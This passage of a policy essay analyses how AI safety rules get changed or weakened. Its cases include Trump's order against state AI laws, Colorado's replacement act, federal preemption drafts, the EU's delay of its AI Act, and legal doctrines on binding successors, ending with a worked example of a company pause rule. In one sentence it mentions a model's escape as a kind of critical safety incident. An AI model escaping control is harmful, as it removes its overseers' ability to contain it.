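2. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
3. States on that list were to lose some federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed, and agencies were to consider similar conditions for other grants.
4. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the FTC was to explain when its own law overrides state rules.
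5. White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws, while sparing rules on child safety and on states' own use of AI.

None of this cancelled a state law. The law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) pointed out a week later that state laws would remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acted. Only the Constitution, a federal statute, a treaty or a rule that an agency made under powers from Congress can override a state law, so a president's opinion that the law is onerous cannot. The order could still lead to lawsuits, put money at risk and create uncertainty.

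The Justice Department created its task force on 9 January, but no other body had met its deadline by late June, according to WLF (2026), a commentary from the free-market Washington Legal Foundation. The Commerce Department had not published its list, which two Republican members of the House had asked in February to include the RAISE Act, S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) reported. The communications commission could not begin its work, which depended on that list.

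The threat of losing broadband money also faded, because nobody had yet offered states the money. About $21 billion was at stake, and the agency in charge said in March that it needed more time to write the conditions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In September it decided to spend part of the money on homes and businesses that still lacked a connection. One estimate in Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) put the cost at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion. The agency planned to issue guidance on the rest once it had a better idea of that cost, and the process could take about nine months.

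One of the administration's two main legal arguments against a law like SB 53 is that a state may not unduly burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California rule on how farmers keep pigs even though most of the pork came from elsewhere. SB 53 resembles that rule because it treats developers from California and elsewhere alike.

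The free speech argument looks more dangerous to SB 53. The order directed the Commerce Department to look for laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated certain kinds of content. A description of a company's own safety tests is more factual and less political than a report on content moderation, which should help California defend SB 53.

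### Colorado gives way

Pressure can work without a ruling, as it did in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act covered discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring, so it was not a frontier safety law, but Trump had named it in his order. On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to block it. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court then put enforcement on hold, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement.

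The new law relies mainly on notifying the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). WLF counted the case as the task force's first win.

Trump's order influenced Colorado less than it appears to have, because the state was already reluctant. Governor Jared Polis expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and legislators postponed it in August 2025, four months before the order. The lawsuit gave the state a reason to hurry. California's leaders wanted their law, so the same pressure would probably achieve less there.

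Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly passing the kind of law Trump had warned against. In July, the FTC voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that a federal regulatory scheme preempts a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. The statement would in any case be only the agency's view of the law, and a judge could disagree with it. By late November, no court had settled the question.

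### Preemption needs Congress

Congress can displace state laws but has struggled to agree on how. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to use a budget bill to impose a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its own outline, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state rules aimed at the development of AI models for three years, while leaving general laws and rules on the use of AI in place. It would also have written several existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Much of SB 53 concerns development, so the draft would probably have suspended that law's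 central duties.

A time limit makes preemption easier to accept, because states get their powers back if Congress does nothing more. But three years is a long time in AI. SB 53 failed to cover an important kind of incident within its first year, and under the draft California might have had to wait until about 2030 to fix the gap.

The compromise pleased few people. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive talks. Anthropic, which would have gained from a single national rule, argued that courts should read preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in favour of the states.

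A Senate draft followed in September, but Congress had enacted nothing by the November elections. Obernolte and Trahan had meanwhile turned to another bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reports. Those are the main subjects of the laws in California and New York.

On 19 November Trahan proposed a different approach, "floor preemption". A federal law would set a minimum, and any state law that protected people better would stand. This would remove most of the threat to SB 53, but courts would have to decide what "better" means. New York requires incident reports sooner than California does, while California protects whistleblowers. A federal law could easily be stronger than a state's on one point and weaker on another.

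Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026). Trump will still be president, so a federal law will need his signature or two-thirds of each chamber. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards lighter rules. It is also likely that nothing passes, as Tsebelis's theory predicts, because the people who must agree have moved further apart. Deadlock in Washington usually hurts safety legislation, but here it protects existing state laws.

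### A new governor in California

Newsom could not run for a third term, and his successor takes office on 4 January 2027. The new governor cannot repeal SB 53 alone. Repeal requires a majority in both houses of the legislature and the governor's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

The governor does control much of the law's administration. Governors appoint the heads of the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and of the Department of Technology, which reviews the definitions in SB 53. They also propose the state budget and can strike out or reduce individual items. This budget power affects one section of the law, which sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but has no effect until the legislature provides money for it.

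A hostile governor could therefore leave the duties in place but underfund the offices that read the reports. The public might not notice for some time, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must publish an anonymised summary of the reports every year, and a summary that was late or had little detail would be an early warning of underfunding.

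Lawsuits are better protected. Californians elect the attorney general separately, so a governor cannot order Bonta or a successor to drop a case against OpenAI, though the governor still has a say in the attorney general's budget. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. Anthropic, which the law regulates, has named one of the report's authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, as a trustee.

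### How the European Union postponed its own law

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The longest set applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI inside products like medical devices. Their makers must manage risks, check their data, keep logs and make sure people can oversee the system. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and lending, and in August 2027 for AI inside products.

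On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its main reason was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. For a change like this to pass, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on the same text. Approval in the Council takes at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

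Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The whole process took a little over eight months. The high-risk duties now start 16 months late, on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products start a year late, on 2 August 2028.

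The legislators also made the law stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that make fake nude images of real people or sexual images of children. The Commission had not proposed the ban. Parliament and the Council added it after xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people around the turn of the year. The ban started to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. Legislators who reopen a law to weaken it can thus also strengthen parts of it, which cannot happen when a president revokes an order.

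The delay mattered little for frontier models, because the AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and the omnibus left the main ones in place. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation.

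### A new parliament and an old Commission president

Europeans elected a new parliament in June 2024, a few weeks after the AI Act's final adoption, and parties to the right of centre gained seats. The new Commission, which took office that December, made competitiveness and simpler rules a priority. The delay did not necessarily result from this turnover.

The change of parliament probably doesn't explain the delay. The old parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Two years later the new one voted to postpone parts of it by a similar margin, so many of the groups that had supported the law must also have supported the delay. The Commission also had the same president, Ursula von der Leyen, when it proposed the Act in 2021 and when it proposed delaying parts of it. Anthropic's safety policy was likewise loosened under the same leader who had introduced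 it.

The late standards justified part of the delay under the first section's rough test, because a company can't show that it meets a standard that does not exist. The test also gives a reason for suspicion, since nobody had found that automated hiring or lending had become less risky. Companies had complained about the burden, and the American government had been pressing Europe to relax its technology rules. If the standards are late again in 2027, the Commission can propose another delay, and repeated delays can postpone a duty indefinitely without anyone voting to repeal it.

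### Speed and publicity compared

| Change | Who had to agree | Time | What the public could see beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Biden's AI order | The president | Hours after taking office | A campaign promise |
| Replacement of Colorado's AI Act | Legislature and governor | 35 days from xAI's lawsuit | A bill and recorded votes |
| Amendment of the RAISE Act | Legislature and governor | About three months from signing | The governor's memorandum and a bill |
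| Digital Omnibus | Commission, Parliament and Council | Just over eight months | A proposal, amendments and votes |
| Federal preemption of state AI laws | House, Senate and president | Not achieved about 17 months after the first Senate vote | Several drafts |

Statutes changed far more slowly than the order, but two American states still changed theirs within a few months. Both governors wanted the changes, so requiring their consent did not protect the laws.

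The European delay and the revocation of Biden's order differed more consistently in how public they were. Opponents of the delay had eight months to argue against it and could see how members of Parliament voted, although the final bargaining was private. Critics of Biden's order had no text to read before it was revoked, and those who relied on it had no chance to save any part. The European notice also let companies plan for 2027.

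One disadvantage of giving notice is that a company that expects a delay may stop preparing. Between November 2025 and July 2026, European firms had to choose between spending money on duties that might not apply and gambling that the legislators would finish in time, which they did.

### Do statutes fix the rules too early?

Opponents of AI laws often argue that the technology changes so fast that a law written for one year's dangers is out of date by the next. Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be as dangerous.

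SB 53 has the same weakness, since it uses computing power to define a frontier model. The Department of Technology must review the main definitions every year in light of new evidence and international standards, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The emergency office has a little more freedom. It can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict, and it must withdraw that permission if the federal rule is no longer as strict.

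New York gave its regulator the power to make rules, which should allow faster changes. The EU delegated more. The Commission can change the computing threshold for the most powerful models, and add to the list of high-risk uses, through a shorter procedure in which Parliament and the Council have a few months to object. Codes of practice and technical standards fill in the details. This delegation led to the trouble in 2025, because the committees responsible for the details missed the deadline legislators had set.

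The record so far supports the objection in part. California's definition of an incident was out of date within a year, and only the legislature can fix it. SB 53's frameworks have not gone out of date in the same way, because each company can rewrite its own. But that flexibility also lets a new chief executive weaken a framework quickly. Legislators can leave the details open and still choose carefully who fills them in. California mostly left that to the companies, New York to a regulator, and the EU to the Commission and standards bodies.

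Early rules also look less rigid when legislators are willing to revise them. New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act before it took effect, and the EU delayed and widened its law within two years. Those changes were slow compared with the pace of AI but quick for legislation. The larger risk may be that legislators find it easier to loosen these laws when companies want that than to tighten them when the evidence calls for it. The EU did add a ban on fake nude images, but that followed a scandal almost every voter could understand, whereas few people will follow an argument about when a model's escape counts as a critical safety incident.

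## Whether leaders should bind their successors, and how to allow revision

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than it was to adopt, so that it binds later decision-makers. People dismayed when Trump revoked Biden's AI order, or when Google deleted its weapons pledge, may wish someone had entrenched those commitments. But an entrenched rule also binds a successor who has good reasons to change it, and a government hostile to AI regulation could entrench a ban on such regulation the same way.

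### The case for leaving successors free

Voters and shareholders often choose new leaders because they want different policies, and their choice means less if the old leaders can make decisions that the new ones can't change. In *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, Gilbert (2019) describes how entrenchment makes law more predictable, so people can rely on it, but also frustrates democratic majorities.

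Present leaders may also be wrong. A rule written in 2023 could require a pause whenever a model passes a test that turns out to measure the wrong ability. Anthropic gave the difficulty of defining thresholds as one reason for revising its policy. Early rules can also protect established companies, which often help to write them. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford a compulsory $20 million audit, but the expense could keep a start-up out of the market.

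One reply is that some mistakes are permanent. A company can resume training after an unnecessary pause, but it cannot get back the copies of a dangerous model once it has released the weights. This is a strong argument for short pauses but a weaker one for long pauses, which can also do permanent harm if patients die waiting for a treatment or a less careful rival takes the lead.

The other reply is that a promise that is slow to withdraw can reassure competitors. Suppose two developers would each pause if they were sure the other would. If either can drop its promise overnight, the other has no reason to rely on it, and neither pauses. A promise that takes three months to withdraw gives each of them at least three months of assurance.

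### Can one legislature bind the next?

Posner and Vermeule (2002) argue in *Legislative Entrenchment* that legislatures should be free to bind their successors. Their example is a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. A later simple majority could get around this by repealing the two-thirds rule first and then the ban, so the rule must also cover its own repeal.

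Posner and Vermeule point out that legislatures already tie their successors' hands in ways that nobody considers illegitimate. If a legislature replaced a park's smooth paths with gravel, a later majority that wanted cyclists back would have to pay for new paths. Posner and Vermeule see no important difference between this obstacle and a legal one. Levinson and Sachs (2015) also find the case for policing only formal entrenchment "uneasy". The two obstacles do differ, though, because a majority that cares enough can pay for new paths, while a 60% majority cannot meet a two-thirds rule however much it cares.

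In *Symmetric Entrenchment*, Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) reply that legislative entrenchment is unconstitutional because it would in effect let Congress amend the Constitution by majority vote. But they would generally accept a supermajority requirement for repealing a rule if passing the rule required the same supermajority, since the higher threshold should improve the rule and stop a narrow majority from protecting its own preferences. By this standard, a law that passed by 51 votes to 49 should not need 67 votes to repeal.

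American courts side with the critics. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that statutes passed by one Congress "cannot bind a later Congress". An 1871 law provided that a new statute would not reduce the penalties for earlier crimes unless it expressly said so. In 2010 Congress cut the penalties for crack cocaine without expressly applying the cut to earlier crimes. The Court still applied the lower penalties to people who committed their crimes before the change but were sentenced after it, because Congress can make its intention clear without stating it expressly.

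A contract can bind a later legislature where a statute cannot. In 1795 Georgia's legislators, many of them bribed, sold a vast area of land to speculators. Voters replaced them to reverse the sale, and the new legislature cancelled it. The Federal Judicial Center's *Fletcher v. Peck* describes how the Supreme Court ruled in 1810 that the cancellation violated the Constitution's protection of contracts against state laws, so the buyers' rights survived.

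Similarly, no UK Parliament can pass laws that future Parliaments cannot change, according to the UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Sovereignty*. Judges have sometimes held that Parliament must use express words to repeal a statute of constitutional importance, but Green (2023) describes the UK Supreme Court as unimpressed when litigants used that idea to defend rights under the Acts of Union.

Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 illustrates the doctrine. It required two-thirds of all MPs to approve an early election. Boris Johnson's government fell short three times in the autumn of 2019, according to the House of Commons Library. The government then set an election date by passing a short bill, which needed only a simple majority, according to the Institute for Government's *Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011*.

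A clause requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal a federal AI law would therefore probably fail in court. Congress can still slow repeal through its internal rules. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) lists rules that require hearings, limit when members may introduce a bill, or require a supermajority at some stage. But each chamber can change its own rules.

### How companies differ from legislatures

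A company's board, like a legislature, may be unable to bind its successors. In 1998 the directors of Quickturn, a maker of equipment for testing chip designs, were resisting a hostile takeover. They adopted a rule that barred any newly elected board from removing a takeover defence for six months if removing it would help the bidder. In *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro*, the Delaware Supreme Court struck down the rule because state law gives a new board full power to manage the company, and any limit on that power must be in the charter.

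The analogy fails because a company can put the limit in its charter if its stockholders approve, and a court will normally enforce it. Delaware lets an ordinary majority of stockholders adopt a supermajority rule that only a supermajority can remove. Rappaport and McGinnis would not want a legislature to adopt such a rule by an ordinary majority.

Companies can also promise by contract to get another party's consent before they act. In 2024 a Delaware court struck down many such terms in an agreement between the investment bank Moelis and its founder. The state legislature responded with a law that broadly permits these agreements. In January 2026 Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the ruling and held that the terms were at most voidable, meaning valid until someone successfully challenges them, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement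 Dispute* (2026).

The democratic objection is also weaker for companies. Most people an AI accident could harm have no vote on who runs the developer, so a new chief executive cannot claim their support for taking more risks. Shareholders who dislike an entrenched safety rule can sell their shares, whereas citizens cannot easily leave their country. But the public did not elect the founders who wrote the rule either. Entrenchment is therefore easier to defend if it stops a company from endangering outsiders than if it mainly keeps the founders in control.

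### Procedures that slow change

**Notice, reasons and a waiting period.** A country that wants to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice and explain what extraordinary events justify its decision. North Korea gave notice in March 1993. In June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, it suspended it after talks with the United States. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it had only one day left to wait. The notice period allowed time for talks that probably helped delay the withdrawal by almost ten years. But North Korea also used its old notice to avoid a new wait, so a notice rule should make unused notices expire.

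**Consent of an independent body.** From 1965, American states and counties with a history of racial discrimination in voting needed approval from the Justice Department or a federal court before they changed their election rules. The department blocked more than 700 changes between 1982 and 2006. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed approval. Texas announced the same day that it would enforce a voter identification law that a court had refused to approve. The approval requirement had prevented changes outright, but it stopped working as soon as the department and the courts lost the power to refuse them.

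If a company's directors serve **staggered terms**, with a third standing for election each year, a newcomer needs two elections to win a majority. *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) studied hostile bids between 1996 and 2000 and found that no bidder came close to winning control by election against a staggered board that it could not circumvent. Such a board raised a target's chance of staying independent from 34% to 61%, according to NBER's *The Powerful Anti-takeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002).

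The same protection can keep bad managers in place, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Staggered Boards and Firm Value, Revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2014) found that companies with staggered boards tend to be worth less than others, but that companies gained value after adopting a staggered board.

Staggered terms achieve little if a new leader can dismiss everyone at once. Members of the Federal Trade Commission serve seven-year terms, and the law let a president remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) recounts that Trump nevertheless removed two of them in March 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three on 29 June 2026 that the restriction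 was unconstitutional, overruling a 1935 precedent. DLA Piper (2026) noted that a ruling the same day left the Federal Reserve as an exception. If Congress created an AI commission with staggered terms, a president could probably still replace its members immediately.

**Sunset and review clauses.** A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Posner and Vermeule call it the mirror image of entrenchment, because the rule lapses if a later legislature does nothing. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years. The ban expired in September 2004, so its opponents never needed the votes to repeal it. A sunset clause in an AI safety law would give opponents the same advantage. Sunset clauses are better suited to emergency powers, which should lapse if nobody can justify them.

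A review clause requires someone to reconsider a rule but leaves the rule in force in the meantime. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act required the prime minister to arrange a review in 2020. By then, both main parties had promised to repeal the Act, so the review probably had little influence on Parliament's decision to repeal it in 2022.

**One-way rules** are easier to tighten than to loosen. Under US law, the Energy Department may raise efficiency standards for household appliances but not lower them. In January 2001, in the last days of Bill Clinton's presidency, the department raised the standard for home air conditioners by 30%. George W. Bush's officials tried to reduce the increase to 20%, but a federal appeals court stopped them in 2004.

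A one-way rule is much weaker if the body it binds can repeal it. The House of Representatives, for example, has at times required a three-fifths majority to raise income tax rates. Democrats removed that rule in 2019 and Republicans restored it in 2023, each by a simple majority.

Officials can also evade a one-way rule by changing a definition. In 2020 Trump's Energy Department decided that each nozzle of a shower counted as a separate showerhead with its own water limit. Posner and Vermeule had anticipated such evasion. In their example, a legislature could get around a ban on bicycles in a park by defining newer bicycles as another kind of vehicle, ordering the police to ignore cyclists, giving fined cyclists a tax cut, or reclassifying the park as a "recreational area".

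It can also be hard to tell whether a change to an AI company's policy tightens or loosens it. Anthropic's 2026 revision required more disclosure but reduced the duty to pause. A one-way rule could require the company to split such a revision, so that the stricter parts take effect at once and the looser parts go through the slower procedure.

### A new chief executive and a pause rule

Suppose an AI company has promised to pause training of any model that crosses a danger threshold until its safeguards are ready. A new chief executive takes over on 1 March, just after a model has crossed the threshold. The safeguards will take 200 days to prepare, and the pause will cost $100 million, or $500,000 a day. The chief executive wants to drop the rule.

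If the rule is a plain company policy, the chief executive can approve a new version on 1 March and resume training the next day. Even under California's SB 53, the public might not learn of the change until the end of March. The chief executive may not need to change the policy at all, since the company could reinterpret the test and decide that the model never crossed the threshold.

Under a 90-day notice rule, a company that publishes its plan to resume training, with reasons, on 1 March cannot resume until 30 May. Meanwhile, employees can object, customers can ask questions, rivals can adjust their own plans, and the board can overrule the chief executive. None of them has to act, so the rule guarantees only delay and publicity.

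The delay can still change the decision. In the first section's example, breaking the promise cost the successor $70 million in all. Without a notice rule, the new chief executive drops this $100 million pause. With one, the company has to spend $45 million on the first 90 days whatever happens, so dropping the rule saves only $55 million. That is less than $70 million, so the chief executive keeps the pause. If a pause lasts d days and the notice period is n days, the chief executive keeps it when

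0.5 × (d − n) < 70.

The longest pause the company would complete is therefore just under 140 days without notice and just under 230 days with 90 days' notice. This assumes that the company gets no safety benefit from a pause it ends early, and that the daily cost stays the same.

The chief executive can avoid this calculation by giving notice on taking office, before any model has crossed the threshold, and relying on that notice later, as North Korea did. The chief executive could also delete the notice rule first, unless the rule covers its own removal. If the rule is in the company's SB 53 framework, skipping the notice would probably break state law, but the fine would be small. A notice rule meant to bind a new board is safer in the charter, given the Quickturn ruling. Short delays are not unlawful in themselves, since the lower court in that case upheld a by-law that delayed stockholder-called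 meetings by 90 to 100 days.

If the rule requires an outside trustee's consent, the result depends on why the chief executive wants the change. If the test gave a false alarm, a trustee with good technical advice might confirm this within two weeks, and training could resume in mid-March, much earlier than under the notice rule. If the real reason is that a rival is catching up, the trustee can refuse, and the pause lasts until the safeguards are ready in mid-September. A competent trustee can tell good changes from bad ones, whereas a notice rule delays both equally. But the public may learn nothing about the dispute unless the trustee has to publish a decision.

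This rule has weak points too. The company could withhold evidence from the trustee, move the training run to an affiliate that the rule does not cover, or wait for a friendlier trustee. The trustee could also block a sensible change by not answering, so the rule needs a deadline for the trustee's response.

The board may also be able to bypass the trustee legally. Laster's *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.* (2026), a Delaware ruling, approved a settlement over an agreement that gave an insurance company's founders and other early owners a veto over many board decisions. The insurer's board can now act without their consent if it reasonably decides that its legal duties require this, normally after giving them notice and a hearing. If the trustee's veto had a similar exception, the AI company's directors could argue that falling behind a rival would breach their duty to stockholders.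 The trustee would then have a right to be heard and to sue, but no firm veto.

A company could combine the two rules, so that a change takes effect immediately if the trustee agrees and after 90 days' public notice if the trustee refuses. The company could then correct a faulty test within days, with the trustee's agreement. The trustee could no longer prevent a change, but a board might be more willing to adopt such a rule, and a court more willing to uphold it.
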